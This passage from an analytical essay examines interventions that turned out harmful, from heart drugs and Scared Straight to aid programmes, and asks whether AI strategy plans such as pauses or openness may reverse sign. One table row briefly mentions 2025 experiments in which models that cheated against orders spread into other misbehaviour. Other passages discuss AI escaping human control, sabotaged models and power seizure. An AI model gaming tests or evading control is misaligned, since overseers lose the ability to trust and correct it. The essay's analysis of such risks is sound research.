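| 40% | 5% | 10% | 16% |

The middle column uses the largest set of trials, and its range of 2% to 10% includes the 5% and 7% found for new treatments. This range is a reasonable estimate for practices that researchers chose to test, though none of the studies measured it directly. If researchers are much more likely to test doubtful practices, the share among all practices in use is lower.

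Novella argues that the ideal rate of reversal is above zero, because doctors who never adopted a treatment that later failed would be demanding so much evidence that patients missed out on useful ones. The harm from adopting a bad treatment depends partly on how soon somebody tests it. Of the reversed practices in the cancer journals, the typical one had been in use for at least nine years before the trial that counted against it, and one had been in use for fifty.

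## Social programmes and development aid that turned out to harm

Unlike new drugs, new social programmes usually don't have to pass trials before they are introduced. Governments and charities often adopt a programme because it sounds sensible and the people running it believe in it, and they may not learn for years whether it works. One popular programme meant to keep teenagers out of prison seems to have made them commit more crime.

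### Scared Straight

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began inviting teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, into the prison. They confronted the visitors aggressively and described life inside, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The idea was that teenagers who knew what prison was like would try harder to stay out of it.

The 1979 television documentary Scared Straight, about the programme, reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme. It appealed to people who wanted to get tough on crime, gave prisoners a way to do some good, and was cheap, with one version in Maryland costing less than a dollar per participant.

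The documentary didn't follow similar teenagers who hadn't visited the prison. When a researcher followed such a group in New Jersey, 89% committed no new offence in six months. This makes a 94% success rate over three months much less impressive than it sounds.

Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) gathered every trial they could find that had assigned young people to a prison visit or to nothing, at random or by a similar method such as alternation. Their review, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, was published through both Cochrane and the Campbell Collaboration, two networks that combine the results of trials. It covers nine American trials, reported between 1967 and 1992, with 946 participants. Seven had figures that could be combined.

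| Trial | Reoffended after a visit | Reoffended without one | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 |
| Michigan, 1979 | – | – | 1.05 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 |
| Texas, 1981 | 36–39% | 28% | 1.48 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 |

The odds of reoffending are the number who reoffend divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio compares the two groups. A ratio above 1 means the visitors did worse, as they did in all seven trials. The combined ratio was 1.72, with a margin of error from 1.13 to 2.62. If 30% of a group would have reoffended anyway, a ratio of 1.72 raises the share to about 42%, or one extra reoffender for every eight teenagers who visit.

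Only the New Jersey trial and the first Michigan trial were convincing on their own, and the New Jersey trial was seriously flawed because three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers to it had assigned them incorrectly. Without that trial, the combined ratio falls to 1.47, with a margin from 1.03 to 2.11, so the evidence of harm weakens but remains. The two trials that the reviewers couldn't combine with the others found little difference between the groups.

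### Why the visits might backfire

The researcher who ran the New Jersey trial suggested that the visits might make the prisoners seem glamorous, or that teenagers might take the intimidation as a challenge and try to prove they weren't scared. If so, a harsher session should do more damage. But Petrosino and colleagues point out that one of the worst results came from the first Michigan programme, which was described as a tour of a reformatory, with no mention of a presentation by inmates.

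Another explanation is that bringing troubled teenagers together lets them learn bad behaviour from one another and win approval for it. This would apply to quiet tours as well as visits that involved shouting. But in most of these programmes the teenagers spent only a few hours together, and many effective programmes for young offenders also bring them together in groups. None of the trials measured the steps between the visit and the later offence, so they can show that the visits probably did harm but not how.

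The organisers of the California trial could easily have missed the harm if they had measured only attitudes. Visitors to the prison did better on all eight measures of attitude, but more of them were arrested. Attitudes were a surrogate outcome, like the extra heartbeats that the heart drugs suppressed. In the Illinois trial, the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys all supported the programme, although the visitors had more contact with the police afterwards.

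When the California results came out, officials ended the evaluation but kept the programme. A television series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, later became the most popular in its channel's history. Its producer, who had also made the 1979 film, objected that the trials were old and that the visits had changed. MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary from a policy evaluation unit in Manchester, also calls the evidence dated. The objection is reasonable, because a gentler modern programme might have a different effect. But the older programmes already ranged from educational talks to threats, and their results didn't improve between 1967 and 1983. Showing that the new version works would require a new trial.

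### A harm that took thirty years to appear

Scared Straight caused harm within months, but the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study seemed for many years to have had no effect. Richard Clark Cabot, a Boston doctor, founded it in 1935. According to *When Helping Hurts*, an episode of the Freakonomics podcast, he was appalled by how many boys from Boston's juvenile court reoffended. He was convinced that what we now call mentoring would prevent this, though he didn't have the evidence.

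The study took boys from two poor areas near Boston. Of these, 325 received help and a carefully matched group of 325 did not (McCord and McCord, 1959, *A Follow-up Report on the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study*). The help included family guidance, medical care and academic assistance, and lasted about five years on average. The organisers chose at random which boy in each matched pair received it. They included well-behaved boys as well as difficult ones and didn't rely on volunteers, so the results couldn't simply reflect which families had asked for help.

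Researchers compared the groups in 1948 and 1956 and found no difference in criminal behaviour. *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) then traced the men through court, hospital and other records, and compared 253 who had remained in the programme after 1942 with their 253 matched controls. Many of the treated men remembered the help as useful, but as a group they had worse outcomes than the controls for crime, health, early death, occupational status and job satisfaction. Northeastern University, whose researchers later took over the study, reports that the treated men were significantly more likely to have committed two or more crimes, to suffer from alcoholism or mental illness, and to die before 35.

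Each of these findings is uncertain, because comparing two groups on many outcomes is likely to produce a few differences by chance, and 253 pairs is a small sample for something as rare as early death. But the significant differences covered several parts of life and were in the same direction. A counsellor who saw grateful boys and had no control group couldn't have detected any of them. The treated boys received several services, so the comparison couldn't identify which part did the damage.

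The study shows that an early finding of no effect does not rule out later harm. If evaluation had stopped in 1956, we would have concluded that the programme wasted money but did no harm. Most evaluations of crime prevention follow people for a year or less.

### How often crime prevention backfires

These two programmes are famous because they failed so badly, which means we can't use them to judge how common harm is. The Campbell Collaboration's reviews give a better idea, because the organisation searches for unpublished trials as well as published ones and includes them whatever their results. Fifteen of its reviews cover programmes aimed at individuals, including parent training, mentoring, drug treatment and boot camps. Together they contain 574 studies with comparison groups, which report 645 separate effects on crime.

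Of those effects, 22 (3.4%) were harmful, meaning that the treated group committed significantly more crime than the comparison group. Another 61% were null and about 36% were beneficial. The programmes with harmful effects were not necessarily bad on balance, and ten of the 22 studies also found neutral or good effects on other outcomes.

The 22 harmful results were unevenly spread across types of programme. They included two of the seven Scared Straight trials, two of ten studies of follow-up police visits after reports of family violence, five of 32 studies of boot camps, and one of 53 studies of programmes against school bullying. Seven types of programme, including mentoring and early parent training, had none. Five harmful results came from drug courts, which supervise treatment for offenders, but across 154 studies these courts reduced reoffending by 12% on average. Poor local management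 may therefore explain the five harmful results better than a flaw in the idea of drug courts.

Boot camps may have done worse than the comparison groups partly because of what they displaced (*d*). In some of the juvenile trials, the comparison group received drug counselling and basic education while the boot camp group did physical drills. A camp could then look harmful even if it was slightly better than no programme.

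As in the cancer trials, chance could account for perhaps as many as 16 of the 22. But counting significant results can also miss harm. Five of the seven Scared Straight trials count as null results, though all seven pointed towards harm and the combined result was clearly bad. If a programme raises reoffending from 30% to 40%, a trial with 50 people in each group has only about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 350 people in each group.

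Crime prevention as a whole still seems to do some good. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 reviews of programmes for juvenile offenders and found a small average reduction in reoffending. The correlation was −0.09, equivalent to about 45.5% of participants reoffending instead of 54.5%. Someone who knew only that a programme belonged to this group should expect a modest benefit, with some risk of harm.

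Effects are even smaller in large school trials. Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis examined 141 trials, with about 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by two official or charitable funders in Britain and the United States. The average gain in attainment was 0.06 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average pupil and one at the 84th percentile. The typical margin of error was about 0.15 either way, so an average result was compatible with effects from a loss of 0.09 to a gain of 0.21. A school therefore can't tell from most of these trials whether a programme does slight good or slight harm.

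### Predicting the sign of an aid programme

A charity that wants to know whether a programme will help in one country often has to rely on a trial from another. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) tested how far such results carry over. Her data came from AidGrade, an organisation she had founded that collects evaluations of development programmes. The data covered 20 types of programme, such as cash payments to families who keep their children in school, and included 15,024 estimates from 635 papers. About three-quarters of the evaluations were randomised.

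Two trials of the same kind of programme can produce different results because each has a limited number of participants, or because the programme really works better in one place than in another. Vivalt separated these sources of variation by estimating τ² (tau squared), a standard measure of how much the true effects differ between studies. A programme that helps in one place will probably help in the next if τ² is small compared with the average effect, but could easily do harm there if τ² is large.

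Collins reports in *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, that using one study to predict another gave the right sign for the effect 61% of the time for the median combination of programme and outcome, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple forecast of the effect's size was typically wrong by about 249%. An undated set of slides by Vivalt put the figure for the sign at 67%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method and data.

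The 61% could arise, in a simplified case, if a type of programme had a positive effect in 73% of places and a negative effect in the other 27%. The effects in two places chosen at random would then have the same sign with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. A programme can therefore help in nearly three-quarters of places even though the result of one trial poorly predicts the result of another.

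The 61% figure doesn't mean that 39% of aid programmes do harm, because many effects are so close to zero that a small change in circumstances or sampling error can turn a tiny gain into a tiny loss. An early draft, discussed on the EA Forum under the title *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?*, gives a more direct measure of harm. It found that 37% of results were significantly positive, 58% were insignificant and 5% were significantly negative. After one significantly positive result, the next had only about a 32% chance of also being significantly positive, and a 7% chance of being significantly negative.

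In another EA Forum discussion, about whether her results undermine evidence-based aid, Vivalt resisted summarising the problem in one number, because how much variation is left unexplained depends on the model. A model that includes who ran a programme and how they ran it can predict better than a single earlier trial. For example, programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics. Geography helped surprisingly little, and a result from Kenya didn't predict other results from Kenya very well.

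The economist Rachel Glennerster thinks that generalising is much less of a problem than Vivalt suggests, and doubts her way of measuring it. Glennerster and Mary Ann Bates recommend asking why a programme worked and whether the same conditions hold elsewhere. For instance, we don't need a trial to know that free mosquito nets will do little where there is no malaria. Vivalt agreed that theory should help, but worried that small details of implementation might often matter more than the mechanism. If she is right, a charity that understands why a programme works can still be wrong about whether it will help or harm when moved or expanded.

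### No Lean Season

Expanding a programme called No Lean Season eliminated its benefit but didn't make it harmful. In northern Bangladesh, many farm workers have little work in the months before the rice harvest, and their families go hungry. In a trial that began in 2008, economists offered households $8.50, about the price of a bus ticket, if someone left to find work elsewhere. The offer persuaded 22% of households to send a migrant, and their families' consumption rose significantly.

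The charity Evidence Action turned the idea into a large programme of small travel loans, which GiveWell placed among its top charities. A much larger trial in 2017 found that the loans had not led more people to migrate or raised their families' income or consumption. GiveWell withdrew its recommendation, and Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019.

Later research suggested that the loan officers had lent mainly to people who would have migrated anyway. If so, the original idea could still be sound, because the loans did not reach the people whose decisions they might have changed. The borrowers seem to have been no worse off, so *h* was not large even though *b* fell to about zero. The programme could still have caused a net loss through *d*, because donors could have spent the money on something else.

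After the programme had won donors and a recommendation, Evidence Action tested it again and published a result that ended it. Few organisations have a reason to do that, so other programmes may have lost their benefits during expansion without anyone finding out.

### When testing is cheap

Software companies can test an idea by showing a new version of a page to some users and the old version to the rest. A test may take a week or two and include millions of people. Ron Kohavi, who led this work at Microsoft, and his colleagues reported that about a third of the ideas tested there improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. At the search engines Bing and Google, where engineers had already made most of the easy improvements, only about 10% to 20% of tests had positive results.

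| Results | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention, 645 effects | 36% | 61% | 3% |
| Development aid, early draft of Vivalt's study | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Ideas tested at Microsoft | about a third | about a third | about a third |

The share of successes is similar in all three rows, but the share of failures that are clearly harmful is much higher at Microsoft. This is probably partly because its tests are larger. With millions of users, a company can detect harms far too small to show up in a trial with a hundred teenagers, so some results that count as null in social policy would count as harmful at Microsoft. Companies also test ideas that charities would discard before a trial, because a bad web page costs little and an engineer can remove it the same day.

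The comparison has limits. A company usually changes a product that already works well, so there are more ways to make it worse than better, whereas a mentoring scheme often replaces nothing. A drop in clicks also matters much less than an increase in crime or early deaths.

Even a test with millions of users can give the wrong sign if it measures the wrong thing. Kohavi and his colleagues described a Bing experiment in which a bug showed people very poor search results. Searches per person rose by more than 10% and revenue per person by more than 30%, because users had to search again and clicked on more advertisements.

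### What the counts leave out

In all three fields, most ideas produced no clear improvement, even though the people who proposed them presumably expected one. The rates of significant harm in crime prevention and aid are close to the 5% and 7% for new medical treatments. But these rates cover only the programmes that someone chose to evaluate, in the form they had during the trial.

As in medicine, officials may ask for a trial mainly when they already doubt a programme, which would make harm look more common than it is. But organisers who agree to a trial may be more careful than those who refuse, and researchers tend to watch a programme more closely than its usual managers would, which would make harm look rarer than it is. It is unclear which effect is larger.

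Published studies make programmes look more successful than they are. Of the 22 crime-prevention studies that found harm, 15 came from dissertations or unpublished government reports, so a search of journals alone would have found only seven. Collins describes a similar gap for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation presents a choice. In academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who took up an offer by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials by two American nudge units, whose results were reported whether or not a journal would publish them, the average was 1.4 points. Selective publication explained about 70% of the difference.

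Trials also miss harm that arrives late or falls on people outside the study. The crime-prevention count doesn't include the Cambridge-Somerville study, because none of the fifteen reviews covered it. A programme counted among the 61% with no effect would stay there even if it began to damage its participants' health twenty years after the last interview.

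## Why AI strategy is prone to reversals

Doctors counted deaths and found that the heart drugs did harm, and criminologists counted offences and found the same of the prison visits. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a pause in AI training would prevent or cause, so people who plan for advanced AI have to look for their mistakes mainly by argument. The table compares the cases, including the two laboratory tests and, in the last two rows, the best-known failures from medicine and social policy.

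| Plan | Overlooked consideration | How long it took to notice | Could anyone measure the outcome? | Is the sign still disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund nanotechnology | It could also produce weapons; five more arguments followed | No delay: much of the ladder was in print by 1986, before anyone could build the technology | No | Yes |
| Build a superintelligence soon | It may have bad aims, and more time may help to prevent this | About six years | No | Yes |
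| Publish AI research | A careful developer loses its lead | 22 days after OpenAI's launch | Some misuse, but not the effect on a race | Yes |
| Pause large training runs | Computing power accumulates and allows a sudden jump | No delay: critics objected before anyone tried a general pause | No | Yes |
| Promise to pause alone | Less careful rivals take the lead | No delay: METR gave a warning in 2023, but Anthropic changed its promise only in 2026 | No | Yes |
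| Forbid a model to cheat | Cheating against orders can spread to other misbehaviour | Unclear; experiments showed it in 2025 | Yes, in particular models | Yes, because models differ |
| Publish warnings about AI | Models may learn bad behaviour from them | Up to 24 years, from Yudkowsky's warnings in 2001 to Turner's argument in 2025 | Only the side effect | Yes |
| Suppress extra heartbeats | The drugs increased deaths | Less than two years from the start of the trial | Yes | Not for survivors of heart attacks |
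| Take teenagers to see a prison | The visits increased offending | A trial found harm in 1967, before the idea became popular | Yes | Only for newer versions |

In each case, the planners focused on one effect, and a different effect caused problems. Cardiologists focused on extra heartbeats, while OpenAI's founders focused on who would own the technology. The planners often achieved the effect they intended. The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, and openness helped OpenAI recruit.

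People noticed the problem sooner in most of the AI disputes than in medicine, because a blogger can write an objection in an evening, while a trial takes years. But argument hasn't settled any of the five strategic questions at the top of the table, whereas a trial with 1,498 patients settled the heart drug question for similar patients. In the laboratory tests, researchers measured misbehaviour precisely but still disagree about what to do, because results vary between models and test scores are only a proxy for the harm developers fear.

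Noticing a problem also didn't guarantee that anyone would act on it. The prison visits spread after a trial had found them harmful, and Anthropic left its promise in place for more than two years after METR's warning.

### Bostrom's four explanations

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom suggested four possible reasons why the practical conclusion keeps switching as people think harder. He thought these reversals were especially likely to trouble a thoroughgoing utilitarian, who cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live.

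One reason is that a utilitarian's goal extends far beyond familiar experience. Billions of people have tried to have a healthy family and a successful career, and learned from the results. Evolution may also have given us wants that we have some chance of satisfying. But most of what a utilitarian cares about lies in the distant future, perhaps in civilisations far more advanced than ours, which nobody has experienced.

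The cases support only part of this explanation. A reversal doesn't require an unfamiliar goal, since cardiologists had the familiar goal of keeping patients alive and still chose drugs that killed people. But unfamiliar goals do help explain why the AI disputes last so long, because people can't learn from the results of earlier attempts.

Bostrom's next reason was that the goal itself can be hard to understand. If the universe is infinite, for example, it may already contain infinite amounts of happiness and suffering. Adding a finite amount of happiness would not change these totals, so it is unclear how one action could be better than another.

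This explains little about the cases in the table, because most people who disagree about pauses or openness want to avoid the same catastrophes but disagree about what would cause them. The clearest exception is Yudkowsky's early argument, which depended on what follows if life has no meaning. Karnofsky raised another possible exception in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview recorded in July 2025. He wondered whether controlling AI might keep humans, who are intellectually unsophisticated, in charge of the universe forever, imposing their ideas on wiser minds. If that would be bad, safety research could do harm by achieving its goal.

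The third possibility is that we live near a turning point in history, close enough to see roughly what will matter but too far away to see what to do about it. This fits several of the cases well, because the value of a plan depends on how near advanced AI is. Publishing research does less harm when advanced AI is far off, and Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 but a lot of sense in 2026. However, Amodei may have been right both times, since someone who changes plans because circumstances have changed hasn't necessarily overlooked anything.

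Finally, Bostrom suggested that people have recently found new tools of thought and are still making discoveries with them. Similarly, in medicine, randomised trials showed that some treatments doctors had trusted for years were harmful. Yudkowsky found the flaw in his plan after he began to think of intelligence as a process that steers towards outcomes, whatever those outcomes are. But the argument that somebody else will build a dangerous technology anyway needed no new tool, and Drexler had already published several of the other arguments about nanotechnology in 1986. If new tools are the main cause, reversals should become rarer as people run out of discoveries to make with them.

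### When intuition deserves trust

People have good reason to trust an intuition about what an action will do if they understand how the action works or have seen it go well many times. For example, they don't need to calculate the probability that a sandwich will kill them, because they know roughly how food and bodies work and have eaten many sandwiches without dying.

People can easily believe that these conditions hold when they don't. Cardiologists had a plausible mechanism and a long record of suppressing extra beats, but no record of saving lives that way. The organisers of the prison visits also had a mechanism, fear, and a record that looked excellent until someone followed a comparison group. The record needs to show that an intervention achieves its final aim, not just the intermediate one.

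Plans for superintelligence have neither a well-understood mechanism nor a track record. Nobody has seen how a superintelligence behaves, and nobody has halted a comparable technology worldwide and then observed whether the extra time helped. The lack of both explains more of the pattern in the table than any one of Bostrom's four reasons, because it applies to the familiar cases as well as the strange ones.

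Skilled forecasters predict wars and elections better than chance without understanding every mechanism involved. However, they regularly find out whether they were right, and these events depend on people behaving in fairly familiar ways. Their skill could help predict whether a legislature will pass a law on AI, but it is much weaker evidence that they could predict whether the law would make a superintelligence safer.

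### Tools that serve both safety and capability

A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably is a safety measure, but it also makes the AI more useful to anyone who controls it. Karnofsky described several ways such research could backfire. It might draw people away from another approach that would have worked, or convince them that they had solved a problem when they hadn't. Even a method that worked could encourage companies to move faster, or help a small group seize power.

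Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that two of the main dangers call for opposite remedies. Having fewer AI projects, more tightly controlled, would probably reduce the risk that an AI escapes human control, while spreading AI widely would reduce the risk that a few people use it to dominate everyone else. OpenAI's founders faced this problem when they chose openness to prevent a monopoly, then realised it could speed up the most careless developer.

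Suppose that tighter control cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 10% to 6%, but raises the risk of a human seizure of power from 5% to 8%. If only one of these catastrophes can happen, the total risk falls from 15% to 14%. But if tighter control raises the risk of a seizure of power to 10% instead, the total rises to 16%. Whether the policy reduces or increases total risk then depends on a difference of two percentage points in a risk that nobody can measure.

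Karnofsky argued that most policies make power over AI either more or less concentrated, and that even technical research influences policy. He concluded that most work on AI has a high chance, approaching 50%, of doing harm. That conclusion is stronger than his argument supports, because some policies may reduce one danger far more than they increase the other.

Medical treatments can also do good and harm through the same action, but there a trial can add the two together.

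### Rivals who react

Unlike a patient's heart, a company can act strategically, and it may change its plans when a competitor does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of what can happen as a result.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

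A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each chooses the level of safety that is best for itself given what the others choose.

Two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2 both choose complete safety if neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cut its safety level *s* by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.005. But because it already expects to win half the time, its chance of winning and causing a disaster would also rise by 0.005, which cancels the gain.

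If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level *s* at half that capability. A weak team takes large risks because it can win only if its rival is weak too. The stronger team always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader sets its safety level, *s*, equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.3, for example, it sets *s* at 0.3, because if it were any safer, its rival could gain by taking a bigger risk and overtaking it. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%. The next table applies the model's formulas to this example and three others.

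| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest state in the model. Telling teams about their rivals usually raises the danger further, but it lowers the danger in the third row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters little compared with cutting corners. A plan to publish every company's progress could therefore help or hurt, depending on how strong the enmity is and how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. Nobody has measured either for real companies.

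The model leaves out some of the main reasons for sharing information. For example, its teams can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can undermine the trust agreements need. Companies also can't return to complete ignorance, since they test their own AI systems. The model shows how information could make a race more dangerous, but it is weak evidence that more openness between today's companies would do so.

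It also assumes that every team understands the risk and wants to avoid a disaster. Karnofsky thinks that many people in the industry don't believe in the danger. He expects that progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies. Rivals who don't believe in the danger would take few precautions, whatever they knew about one another.

Rivals' reactions were central to the disputes about openness, unilateral pauses and nanotechnology, but played no part in the heart drugs' failure. They also matter less for some AI plans than for others. Karnofsky imagined ten companies with equally capable models. If three make their models impossible to steal, a thief can steal from one of the other seven, so the world gains little. But if attackers have secretly sabotaged seven of the models, having three reliable ones is very valuable.

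Even protection against sabotage might backfire. Wiblin mentioned the idea that the United States and China might hold back from racing because each feared the other had sabotaged its AI. Better protection would remove that fear, and with it a reason to hold back. Karnofsky replied that both sides might race anyway, because each would expect the other to take the risk.

### How far informed people agree

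In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, explained that it was hard to know what to fund because the same change could do good or harm. He called this problem "sign uncertainty" and wrote that it was more common in governance than in the foundation's technical grants. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster progress might make politics less hostile by making everyone richer, or leave too little time to prepare.

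He gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of doing 100 units of good and otherwise no effect. Its expected value is 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. If there is also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 20 units, or one for every $50,000. The grant is still worth something, but it may no longer be the best use of the money. The foundation therefore preferred research into which goals were worth pursuing, training for people who might work on them, and a few aims it had come to think were good, such as better ways to check that advanced AI systems are safe.

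Berger and Oehlsen, the foundation's leaders, later reviewed that period in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They thought that agreement about the worst risks had grown and that there was new experimental evidence about them, but that experts still disagreed about the effects of different policies. The foundation had also deliberately funded people who disagreed, including two groups whose papers gave conflicting evidence on whether language models make biological attacks easier.

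Open Philanthropy also commissioned Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities invited 229 people with relevant knowledge, and 107 responded. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, what overall plan they favoured for getting through the arrival of transformative AI, when they expected it to arrive, and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was. Rethink Priorities released its summary of the answers separately, with rules about how readers could share it. The survey took place just before ChatGPT changed what governments were willing to consider, so respondents were judging a different political situation.

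*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a larger survey that directly measured disagreement about the speed of AI progress. In October 2023, researchers with papers at leading AI venues answered questions including what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

About 35% of survey respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster, while 27% chose the current speed. Large changes were less popular than small ones, with only 4.8% wanting much slower progress and 15.6% much faster. The question specified that any change would affect all projects equally, so worries about rivals getting ahead can't explain the split. Some of it may reflect different values, such as how much people care about curing diseases soon. Only 15% of the people invited took the survey, and opinions may have changed since.

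Recent interviews suggest that people can agree about a danger but disagree about the remedy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But they disagreed about how to govern it, and some explained why particular measures might be worse than the problem.

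Few people who still recommend their own work are as pessimistic about it as Karnofsky. In the interview, Wiblin suggested that some projects were about 60% likely to help and 40% likely to be neutral or harmful, at least over the next few decades. Karnofsky thought that was reasonable for effects of limited scope. For effects on the whole long-term future, he thought the odds were worse than 51 to 49, and that as people learned more, the chance of doing good would get closer to "50+ε%", where ε is a tiny amount.

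*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, an essay co-written by Luc Brinkman, opens with the claim that Karnofsky sees a 49% chance that his actions are making things worse. A footnote explains that this is the writers' paraphrase. Karnofsky didn't give that number, and his remark wasn't only about AI. He said that giving out malaria bed nets would also be close to 50/50 if judged by its effects on all future generations.

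He was more confident about the field as a whole. If each of 1,000 independent projects has a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, the chance that the total is positive is about 73%. With 10,000 projects, it is about 98%. But projects that share a mistaken assumption will fail together. If everyone is working to speed up AI and speeding it up is harmful, adding more projects adds to the harm.

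### Disputed signs and observed harm

People have changed their minds about whether pauses and openness do more good than harm, but nobody has shown that a pause or OpenAI's early publications made a catastrophe more likely. In the heart drug case, researchers observed the reversal by counting the extra deaths among patients who took the drugs. All the cases in the table were chosen because someone reversed an assessment, so they can't show how common reversals are in any of these fields.

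AI strategy may look more prone to reversals than other fields because people argue about it more. Suppose two fields have equally good plans, and each argument about a plan has an independent 10% chance of seeming to reverse its value. If people make two arguments about each plan in one field and ten in the other, 19% of plans in the first (1 − 0.9²) and 65% in the second (1 − 0.9¹⁰) will face at least one apparent reversal. Many writers on AI strategy enjoy finding objections and publish them before anyone has tried the plan, whereas few people wrote long essays against prison visits.

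People who work on AI also agree on a lot. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, found overwhelming support for assessing risks before a model's release, testing it for dangerous capabilities and letting outsiders audit it. Their full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), reports that 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed, on average, with each of the 50 practices it proposed for companies. In the larger survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

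Most of these practices concern how one company should behave, while the disputed plans would change the speed of the whole field or who leads it. It is easier to agree that a company should test its models than to agree on what rivals will do if it stops building them. This agreement is evidence against the claim that every AI intervention is as likely to do harm as good, though it doesn't prove that the practices do good, since doctors also broadly agreed about suppressing extra heartbeats.

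The counterargument explains why apparent reversals might be common, but it doesn't show that the plans are safe. Nobody has measured the harm or benefit of a worldwide pause, and the lack of observed harm would be reassuring only if we had a way to detect harm.

### What rates from other fields can tell us

Interventions in other fields sometimes do harm. Among results with a clear effect, the ratio of good to harmful was about ten to one in crime prevention, seven to one in development aid, four to one for new cancer treatments and one to one for ideas tested at Microsoft. In the first three fields, results with no clear effect were many times more common than harmful ones. People chose these interventions because they expected them to work, and they usually agreed about what counted as success. Plans for AI get less feedback and involve more disagreement, so there is no good reason to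 assume that they never do harm.

We can't tell from those ratios which number to use for AI strategy, because they depend on how large the trials were and which plans researchers chose to test. People have also tried few policies similar to one on superintelligence. The 645 effects in crime prevention came from programmes that many towns had repeated, but superintelligence may arrive only once.

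The rates also don't measure the size of the harm. Suppose a plan has a 36% chance of doing good and a 3.4% chance of doing harm, as in the crime-prevention results. If the benefit and the harm are each 10 units, the expected value is 3.6 − 0.34, or about 3.3. If the harm is 200 units, the expected value is 3.6 − 6.8, or −3.2. Doctors could stop prescribing the heart drugs after the trial, but a mistake that led to human extinction would be permanent.

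Base rates from other fields are most useful for the ordinary parts of an AI plan. A foundation that pays for a course to teach officials about AI can reasonably use the record of other training programmes to estimate whether the officials will learn anything. It can't learn from that record whether officials who know more about AI will slow its development, speed it up or make it safer.

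## Whether repeated reversals settle down

The case for funding nanotechnology reversed several times as people added arguments, so someone who has followed it may well expect another reversal. But probability theory implies that a person who reasons consistently should expect only a limited number of large changes of mind, though some may come after he has to act.

### How many changes to expect

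Suppose an adviser estimates that a plan is worth 10 units but expects the next report to lower his estimate to 6, on average. He already has reason to think the plan is worth 6, so he should change his estimate now. A consistent estimate equals the average of the estimates that might replace it, weighted by their probabilities. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates with this property a martingale.

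The adviser may still know which way his estimate will probably move. An estimate of 10 is consistent with a 90% chance of rising to 12 and a 10% chance of falling to −8, because 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10. The estimate will probably rise slightly, but if it falls, it will become negative.

His uncertainty about the plan's true value limits how many large changes he should expect. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures that uncertainty. Each change in a martingale averages zero given everything he knew before it, so the changes are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to no more than the variance. Every change of size *d* or more adds at least *d*² to the sum of squares, so he should expect at most the variance divided by *d*² such changes. If the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 5, he should expect at most 25 / 2.5² = 4 changes of 2.5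 or more, however many arguments he reads.

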